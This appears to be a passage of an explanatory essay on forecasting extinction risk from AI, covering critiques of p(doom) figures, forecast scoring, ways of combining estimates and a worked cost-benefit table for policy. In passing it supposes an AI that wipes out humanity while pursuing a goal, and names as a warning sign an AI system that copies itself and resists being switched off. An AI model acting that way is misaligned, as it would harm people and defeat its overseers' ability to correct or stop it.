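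That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that XPT participants wrote and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI lowers global temperatures to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks, even in a forecaster with an excellent record. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score. The two differ on only 1% of events, and by so little that the average gap in their logarithmic scores is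 around one in 10,000, which chance can easily obscure.

That conclusion is too strong, because it relies on average scores across all events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to many separate events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of the first 300 happens would be about 5%, so a few hundred such forecasts without an event would be good evidence that 1% is too high. Forecasters can be checked this way on rare events that people survive. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they doubt that the result carries over to superintelligence. They would not believe a forecast of an alien landing just because the forecaster was good at predicting elections.

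If all three routes fail, a sceptic need not accept any estimate, but some estimates can still be more reasonable than others. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Lina Khan's 15% was about a thousand times too high for them to call it optimistic, which makes sense only if the size of the number is meaningful. They also examine only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. They explain that people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. This is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. It is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because a company that builds superintelligence imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

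Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

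Some people withhold a number for other reasons. *Varieties of Doom* lists seven things that "doom" can mean, starting with a feeling that the social world is ending, to explain why its author won't state a p(doom) in public. These outcomes differ morally, so a single percentage would mislead. Forecasters can solve that problem by defining the event more narrowly, and still give a number.

### "We cannot know" and "it will be fine"

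In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras foresaw what would follow. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, presented this as a call for more humility in sweeping judgments about whether AI will be good or bad. Cowen added that extinction was a distant possibility, like every other imagined future, and that society should go ahead with AI.

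Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax. We also couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might want, from buying uranium to converting us to their religion, and conclude that the chance they kill us is 1%, because adding another hundred items would halve the estimate without anyone learning anything about the aliens.

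Cowen's better argument is that people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways in which a society adapts. If he is right, that is a reason to lower an estimate that came out of such arguments, but the phrase "distant possibility" doesn't specify how far. Alexander asked whether it meant 33%, 5% or 1%.

The opposite fallacy is to move from "nobody can show that it is safe" to "it will probably kill us". Ed made this mistake about Yellowstone when he gave an eruption a 5% chance because he knew little about volcanoes. Deep uncertainty should reduce the confidence of someone who puts the chance of disaster at 99%, as well as someone who puts it at one in a million.

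### The dispute of 2026

Ajeya Cotra is very worried about AI and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the size of the risk, but she partly took their side in May 2026. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), she compares science to a court, which ignores rumours about a defendant, even informative ones, because looser rules would invite abuse. She thinks that if governments stopped expecting a scientific basis for policy, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to pass thoughtful AI regulation.

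Such standards develop slowly. Cotra notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about 80 years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. AI changes much faster than the climate. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, the design broke down because developers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their normal work without AI.

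Cotra still thinks researchers "have a shot" at a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards in time. A commenter asked how likely that was, and what probability she gave to human extinction before 2040. The exchange shows the appeal of both positions, since readers want to know what an expert thinks even when the expert believes policy should wait for better evidence.

The argument reached a much larger audience after 8 September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, posted his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that the public would mistake Hubinger's figure for an expert measurement, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Gold agrees that AI poses serious risks, but wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching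 a percentage. Wright made a similar complaint in Gizmodo.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. The article also gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of about 2036, which made his view look more extreme than it was.

These critics are right that a percentage can seem more authoritative because of the job title of the person who gives it. But a warning without a number, such as "AI could kill everyone", is compatible with both 0.01% and 90%, and listeners will interpret it for themselves, as Kennedy did with "a fair chance". A researcher could instead give the number, say that it is a personal judgment, and explain which arguments it depends on. Others gave numbers despite the criticism, including Irving (2026), who put the chance that everyone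 dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) lists small talk, attention and reputation among the common purposes of such forecasts, and helping someone make a decision as a less common one. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help with a decision. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. He thinks they would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer.

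Scenarios would have helped those planners anticipate the laptop, but to decide how many mainframes to build, they would still have needed to estimate how likely it was. An official deciding how to regulate AI likewise needs both scenarios of what could happen and estimates of how likely each one is.

Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe whether those happen. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard on which leading language models estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. According to Harford, the models put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The smaller events can test the models' accuracy. The models' agreement with human experts is only weak evidence that their estimates are right, because they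 were trained on human writing about AI.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist in mathematics, writes as a non-specialist in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He pictures the debate in layers, with the objections that occur to everyone in the first, the standard replies in the second, and replies to those in the third. He realised that his own reasons for dismissing the danger, including the argument that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, had all come from the first layer.

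Gowers describes himself as "far too uncertain" to urge a particular position on anyone. His method is useful for people who are similarly uncertain, because they can check, without first choosing a number, whether their reason for being calm or frightened has a well-known reply. But they can't use it to decide how much to do about the danger. Gowers repeats an argument that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This works only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, and a risk of one in a million is too small to be reduced by that much.

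### One decision across the whole range

Suppose a government thinks that, without new measures, the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is between one in a million and 30%. People have given estimates near both ends. *AI Might Kill Everyone* quotes a philosopher's p(doom) of about 30%, and a commenter on the same page guesses one in ten million for human extinction within ten years.

The government is considering three measures, with invented costs and effects. Testing AI systems costs $10 billion, removes 1% of whatever risk exists, and also prevents $12 billion of ordinary fraud and accidents. A research programme costs $100 billion and removes 10% of the risk. A long halt to the development of more capable AI costs $20 trillion in lost income and removes half of the risk. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000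 trillion. A measure with no side benefits breaks even when:

probability of extinction = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × $8,000 trillion)

For the halt, this is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 8,000), or 0.5%, and for the research it is about one in 8,000. The table shows the average net gain from each measure at the two ends of the range and at the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

| Measure | 1 in a million | 0.38% | 3% | 30% |
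|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | +$2 billion | +$306 billion | +$2.4 trillion | +$24 trillion |
| Research | −$99 billion | +$2.9 trillion | +$24 trillion | +$240 trillion |
| Halt | −$20 trillion | −$4.8 trillion | +$100 trillion | +$1,180 trillion |

Testing is worthwhile at every probability in the range, so the government can go ahead without settling on a single number. Research is a waste of money at one in a million, but the superforecasters and the experts would both support it. The two groups would disagree only about the halt, because its break-even point lies between their medians.

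A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* suggests that decision makers care about whether an action halves the odds of a bad outcome, not about what the odds were. Knowing how much each action reduces the odds is enough to choose between two equally expensive ways to reduce the same risk. But deciding whether to pay for either one also requires the original odds, since halving the risk is worth $4 billion at one end of this range and $1,200 trillion at the other.

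The range alone does not determine whether to halt. The cautious rule favours a halt because at 30%, the worst case, the average loss is $1,220 trillion with a halt and $2,400 trillion without one. The permissive rule allows either choice. Someone who wants a single number and spreads their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude in the range gets an average of 2.4%, and should support the halt. Someone who gives 99% credence to the one-in-a-million estimate and 1% to the 30% estimate gets 0.3%, and should oppose it.

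Counting Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives would lower every break-even point almost to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists.

*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends making decisions without such calculations. People propose actions, criticise them, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out a similar method, robust decision making, in 2003. Analysts use a computer to calculate the results of a proposed plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails badly, change the plan to cope with them, and show decision makers what each version gives up. The aim is a plan that does acceptably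 well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

In this example, the analysts would vary the effect of the halt as well as the probability of extinction. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions backfire, and the halt raises the risk by a tenth instead of halving it, the halt loses money at every probability. The loss is greatest at 30%, where it reaches $260 trillion, so the people most worried about AI have the most to lose if they are wrong about what a halt would do.

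The analysts might then propose a conditional plan. The government spends $50 billion preparing for a halt, but imposes one only if tests reveal an agreed warning sign, such as an AI system that copies itself and resists being switched off. Suppose the sign would appear in 90% of the cases in which AI would otherwise cause extinction and in 10% of the others, and that a halt at that point would still halve the risk. The plan usually avoids the $20 trillion cost of a halt, so its break-even probability is about 0.06%. Superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38%, and experts, who put it at 3%, could both support the plan, although they disagree about an immediate halt.

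The conditional plan depends on the warning coming in time. Irving argues that people will learn the answers to the most important questions about AI too late. If the warning appeared in 10% of the dangerous cases, no more often than in the safe ones, the break-even probability would rise back to about 0.5%.

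## Scoring and combining forecasts

A government that wants to know whether the risk of extinction is closer to 0.38% or 3% must decide whose estimates to trust and how to combine them. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but the people who made them have also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. If the most accurate forecasters agreed about the long run, that would be a good reason to trust their estimates.

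### The XPT's short questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to AI advances that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
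|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic and professional exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would be 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts about AI. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the combined evidence may favor the experts by a factor closer to the two to four that each result gives alone.

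Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. If the superforecasters generally expect less change than the experts, that would explain why they did better on climate and worse on AI.

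Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

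However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule scores well on such questions until something changes. Because it would also give extinction a probability of zero every year, its good record does not support a low estimate.

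The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So people on either side of the debate can't use these results to claim that better forecasters agree with them. A link could still exist, because 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely, and that noise pulls correlations towards zero. The results also don't show whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

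A survey of a very different group gave a similar result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts were close on several AI benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted a best score of 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenues of $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

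### A prize problem solved early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, when the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve another or substantially help solve one. Murphy and colleagues report how the experts' answers varied.

| By the end of | A quarter of experts said at most | Median | A quarter said at least |
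|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics of this kind. Another panelist singled out the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a problem well suited to AI. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several programs that check every step. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another of the seven.

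The LEAP question may not have an official answer for some time. An answer requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that somebody has found a solution with substantial help from AI. A panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expects that understanding the proof will take arduous effort. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* also require publication and then a wait of at least two years before it will consider a solution, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028.

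Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read those rules before he answered. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the rules practically excluded a solution by 2027, and gave 2% for that date, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% still looks excellent as a forecast of whether the Clay institute will have approved a solution by the end of 2027, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it for a forecast of what AI could do in mathematics.

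If we ignore the formalities and count the proof as a success, we should give more weight to the experts who gave it a higher probability. If we had equal trust in an expert who said 20% and one who said 3% before the proof, we should now trust them in the ratio 20 to 3, or about 87% to 13%. But the proof doesn't show that the median expert, at 10% for 2027, was badly calibrated, just as Trump's nomination didn't by itself refute Silver's 2%. Only a forecast very near zero could lose nearly all its credibility from one event.

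These misses should also be counted as one failure, because a solution in 2026 settles the forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 together, and the same progress in AI produced both the Riemann and the Navier-Stokes results. Together with the Olympiad result, they are fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would master mathematics, but weak evidence about forecasts on other subjects and almost none about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

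A forecast can also look worse than it was when people quote only its median. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". A related question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve one of the prize problems and have the proof published in a journal. The median answer was December 2035, but the 17 people who answered also gave a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030, which is high enough that such an early date should not astonish them.

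### Narrow ranges and bold bets

Forecasters often predict a quantity by giving a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Late in 2024, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for such ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. A few months later, before he could grade the answers, he found that many readers had to be wrong whatever happened (Carlini 2025).

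For one question, readers gave a range for the share of other participants that the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Whatever the answer turns out to be, at least half of the ranges will miss it, although each reader claimed only a 10% chance of missing. Any reader could have avoided a miss by answering "between 0% and 100%". Some gave ranges that ended below 50%, a level Carlini thought AI had probably passed before they answered.

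Carlini found that his readers' ranges were too narrow on every question, both among those who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and among those who expected language models never to be useful. A miss on one question would not prove much, since the same event can surprise even careful people all at once. His readers are not a representative sample, and he measured only how wide their ranges were, but the result fits older experiments in which people were wrong far more often than they expected.

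Trusting forecasters based on their rank can make this worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. A careful forecaster gives moderate answers throughout, while a gambler picks one candidate and answers every other question as if that candidate had won. The gambler has an even chance of a superb or a terrible score. If enough people enter, the top-ranked forecaster will probably be a gambler.

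Questions about AI are similarly linked, because faster progress changes the answers to most of them. The people who predicted the most dramatic progress on everything will have some of the best records at the end of 2026. Some of them understood something that others missed, and some made one large bet that paid off. Their scores from a period when AI disappointed people would help distinguish the two groups.

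### Five estimates, one number

If no track record shows whom to trust, a decision maker can combine everyone's estimates. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The ordinary mean is 12%, and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, is about 1 to 245, or a probability of 0.41%. It is calculated by averaging the five base-10 log-odds, which are about −6, −3, −2, −0.95 and 0, to get −2.39, and converting that back to odds.

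The three results differ by up to a factor of 30, so the choice of method can decide a policy. In the earlier example of a government considering a long halt to AI development, the halt was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.5%. The mean and the median are above that threshold, but the geometric mean is not.

| Change to the five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
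| None | 12% | 1% | 0.41% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20% | 1% | 0.63% |
| The lowest falls to one in a billion | 12% | 1% | 0.10% |
| The lowest falls to zero | 12% | 1% | 0 |

The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the five people has judged the evidence correctly and that each is equally likely to be that person. The mean depends heavily on the high estimates. The 50% estimate accounts for more than four fifths of the 12%, while changing the lowest estimate from one in a million to one in a trillion makes no practical difference.

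Using the geometric mean of odds makes more sense if everyone is trying to measure the same thing and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also fits well with Bayes' theorem, because if all five people accept new evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten, the geometric mean of their odds rises tenfold too. With the ordinary mean, the result depends on the order of the steps. Updating each estimate and then averaging gives 31%, while averaging first and then updating gives 58%. The 31% doesn't account for the fact that people with high estimates had more reason to expect the evidence and should now get more weight.

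A median is safest if some answers may be mistakes or jokes, since one person who misreads the scale can hardly change it. But it ignores how far the other answers are from it. If the two highest estimates in the example both rose to 99%, the median would still be 1%.

When forecasts are combined using the geometric mean of odds, a single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%, however high the others are. A single forecast of 100% makes it 100%, and if both are present the result is undefined. Analysts can replace a zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. In one set of forecasts, using one in a million gives 0.41%, while one in a quadrillion gives 0.006%. It is better to ask the forecaster what they meant or to use the median.

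Any of these methods usually beats picking one person at random. The mean is guaranteed to do so under the Brier score. If extinction does not happen, the five people's average penalty is 0.052 and the penalty for their mean estimate is 0.015. If it happens, the figures are 0.808 and 0.771. The improvement is 0.037 in both cases, which is the variance of the five estimates. The geometric mean of odds has the same guarantee under the logarithmic score.

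The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median of participants' forecasts in the XPT was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat a simple trend. These results support combining forecasts but do not settle how to combine estimates of tiny risks. If five people gave answers like those above on many separate questions, the geometric mean would earn a better logarithmic score than the ordinary mean only if fewer than about 3.6% of the events happened. That percentage can't be estimated for catastrophes of this kind because there is no set of comparable cases.

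### Pushing an average toward 0 or 1

An average of forecasts can be too moderate when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of three. All of them now say 75%, so any kind of average is also 75%. But someone who had seen all five pieces would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and say 99.6%.

The usual correction is extremizing, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above one to move the result away from 50%. In this example the right multiplier is five. If all five people had instead read the same article, it would be one, because 75% would already reflect everything they know.

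Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that averages of many people's forecasts matched events better after this correction. One reason they gave is that different people know different things. Another is that someone whose true belief is near 0 or 1 has more room to err towards the middle than away from it, which pulls the mean towards 50%. The median does not have this second problem, so it needs a smaller correction.

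Extremizing is risky for estimates of extinction. Doubling the log-odds turns the geometric mean of 0.41% into about 0.002%. This assumes that the five people have independent reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, but forecasters of AI risk mostly read the same arguments, so much of their evidence is shared.

Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose five people start at 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. Their combined evidence would justify about 99%. Doubling the log-odds would instead lower the average from 1% to 0.01%, because the standard method moves estimates away from 50% when it should move them away from the 0.1% where everyone began. Extremizing is therefore justified only with a good idea of what the forecasters believed at the start and how much of their evidence overlaps.

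### Questions that nobody can score in time

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which grades some forecasters on how well they predict each other. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can grade these predictions within days. If the teams can't communicate and each expects the other to work hard on the question, a team's best guess at the other's answer should be its own best guess at the truth.

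The teams might instead collude, or settle on an easy answer such as 1% without communicating, so the rules must discourage both. Karger and colleagues call the method a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it also helps predict outcomes people can check. On short-term questions, its scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy.

A mistake that both teams share is harder to prevent. If everyone has read the same misleading book, each team earns a reward for predicting how it affected the other. A forecaster who knows of a danger that the other team has overlooked might believe the risk is 5% but expect that team to say 0.4%, and would then score best by writing 0.4%. Organisers can ask forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's, but can grade only the prediction. The XPT's bonuses for predicting other participants therefore rewarded knowledge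 of what forecasters think, and not necessarily knowledge of AI.

Early indicators avoid this problem because forecasts of them can be checked against what happens. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing several that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. But no one has seen the long-run outcome, so how closely an indicator relates to it is a guess. An indicator also needs to be both relevant and easy to grade, and some may meet only one of these requirements.

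One XPT question was whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09, so we will probably learn very little about which group to trust after several years of waiting. The result will also be better evidence of when AGI arrives than of its effects.

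Conditional forecasts, like those behind the cruxes in the 2023 project, are meant to link short-term and long-term forecasts. Organisers can score the forecast of the 2030 event on time, but they still can't score the estimates for 2100 that depend on it. Only one of those estimates will ever apply, since the event either happens or doesn't.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about what to do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is on a dangerous path, where the chance of extinction is 40% if governments don't halt AI and 20% if they do. On a safe path, the risk is zero. Governments are more alert on the dangerous path, so they have a 50% chance of halting AI there, compared with 5% on the safe path. An accurate forecaster would then give extinction a 14% chance if governments halt AI and a 5% chance if they don't. These forecasts make a halt appear to triple the risk, when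 it would actually halve it. Forecasters could avoid this distortion by estimating what would happen if governments decided by tossing a coin, but no one could score those estimates.

### Setting a probability now

Nearly all the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions that resolved within a few years, so advice on forecasting extinction has to rely on that evidence. A good start is to write down the event, the date and what would settle the question. Mayland first looks for "almost legalistic" details of this kind, and the two-year rule changed his forecast more than anything he knew about mathematics. For AI risk, the corresponding details are whether permanent disempowerment counts and whether the estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

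The XPT results support starting from a trend or base rate and departing from it only for a stated reason. For the arrival of powerful AI, the trend is steep and forecasters have underestimated progress. For extinction there is no trend, so forecasters have to start from reference classes and should try several. Writing the estimate both as a percentage and as "1 in X", next to a few familiar risks, shows whether it depends on the format.

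Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a lesson in probability lasting less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each year of the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. People can also test themselves by giving 90% ranges for 20 quantities and then looking up the answers. A well-calibrated person would miss about two on average, and would miss five or more less than 5% of the time, so five or more misses are a good reason to widen future ranges. Such exercises can teach people to judge when they are 90% sure, but cannot teach them to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

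Estimates are most useful when forecasters write them down before anyone discusses the question, because discussion makes their errors more alike. The median is a sensible default for combining estimates, given its record in the XPT and because a few stray zeros barely change it. Reporting the individual estimates as well lets readers see whether a median of 1% comes from people who all said about 1% or from people whose answers ranged from one in a million to 50%.

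Mayland also imagines that his forecast has failed and asks why, a technique that planners call a pre-mortem. On the prize problems, he concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it. One skilled forecaster's habit is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, but the exercise takes only a few minutes. Recording in advance how much a future event should change the estimate also helps. Someone at 1% who wrote in 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2030 would double their odds should now be at about 2%. If they are still at 1%, they can compare their reasons with that record while they still remember being surprised.
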